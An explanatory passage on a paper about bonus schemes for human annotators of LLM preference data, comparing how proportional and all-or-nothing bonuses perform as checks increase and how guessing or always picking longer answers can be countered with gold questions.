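*How Humans Help LLMs* compares both schemes with an ideal in which the company can see exactly how careful each annotator is. As the company checks more labels, its shortfall from that ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/n with a proportional bonus and 1/√(n log n) with an all-or-nothing one, where n is the number of checks. Going from 50 checks to 200 would cut the first shortfall to a quarter of its size, but the second only to about 43%. No other kind of bonus can improve on the 1/n rate.

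More checks help an all-or-nothing bonus less than a proportional one because annotators respond to them. More checks make the test more precise, so a sensible annotator can take less care and aim closer to the pass mark with less risk of falling below it by accident. Some of the luck that the extra checks should have removed therefore remains. With a proportional bonus, good and bad luck on individual pairs average out.

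These rates describe how fast the shortfalls shrink, not which scheme is better for a particular number of checks. They also rest on the assumptions that annotators dislike risk, can adjust their care by any small amount, and find each further improvement at least as hard as the last, and that pay stays within fixed limits. If an annotator cared only about her average pay, luck wouldn't matter to her, and a well-designed proportional bonus would reach the ideal with any number of checks. If she could choose only among a few fixed levels of effort, an all-or-nothing bonus would approach the best result possible at those levels exponentially fast. The team considers a continuous range of effort more realistic.

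Liu and colleagues see one advantage in the all-or-nothing bonus. It lets a company steer annotators towards a chosen standard by setting the pass mark there, whereas a proportional bonus gives the company less control over the standard they reach. Neither paper compares the two schemes on paid annotators, so it is unknown whether people would respond as the theory predicts.

A proportional bonus also has to allow for guessing. Someone who tosses a coin would match on about 25 of the 50 pairs and earn £5 at 20p each. The company could pay only for matches beyond the first 25, at a higher rate.

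An annotator who always picks the longer answer would still match herself on all 50 pairs and collect the full bonus under either scheme without reading anything. The theory doesn't cover this case because it models carelessness as coin-tossing. Paying for consistency could even encourage other annotators to copy her. The company could instead base much of the bonus on gold questions, with the shorter answer right in half of them. She would get only half of those right, no better than guessing.
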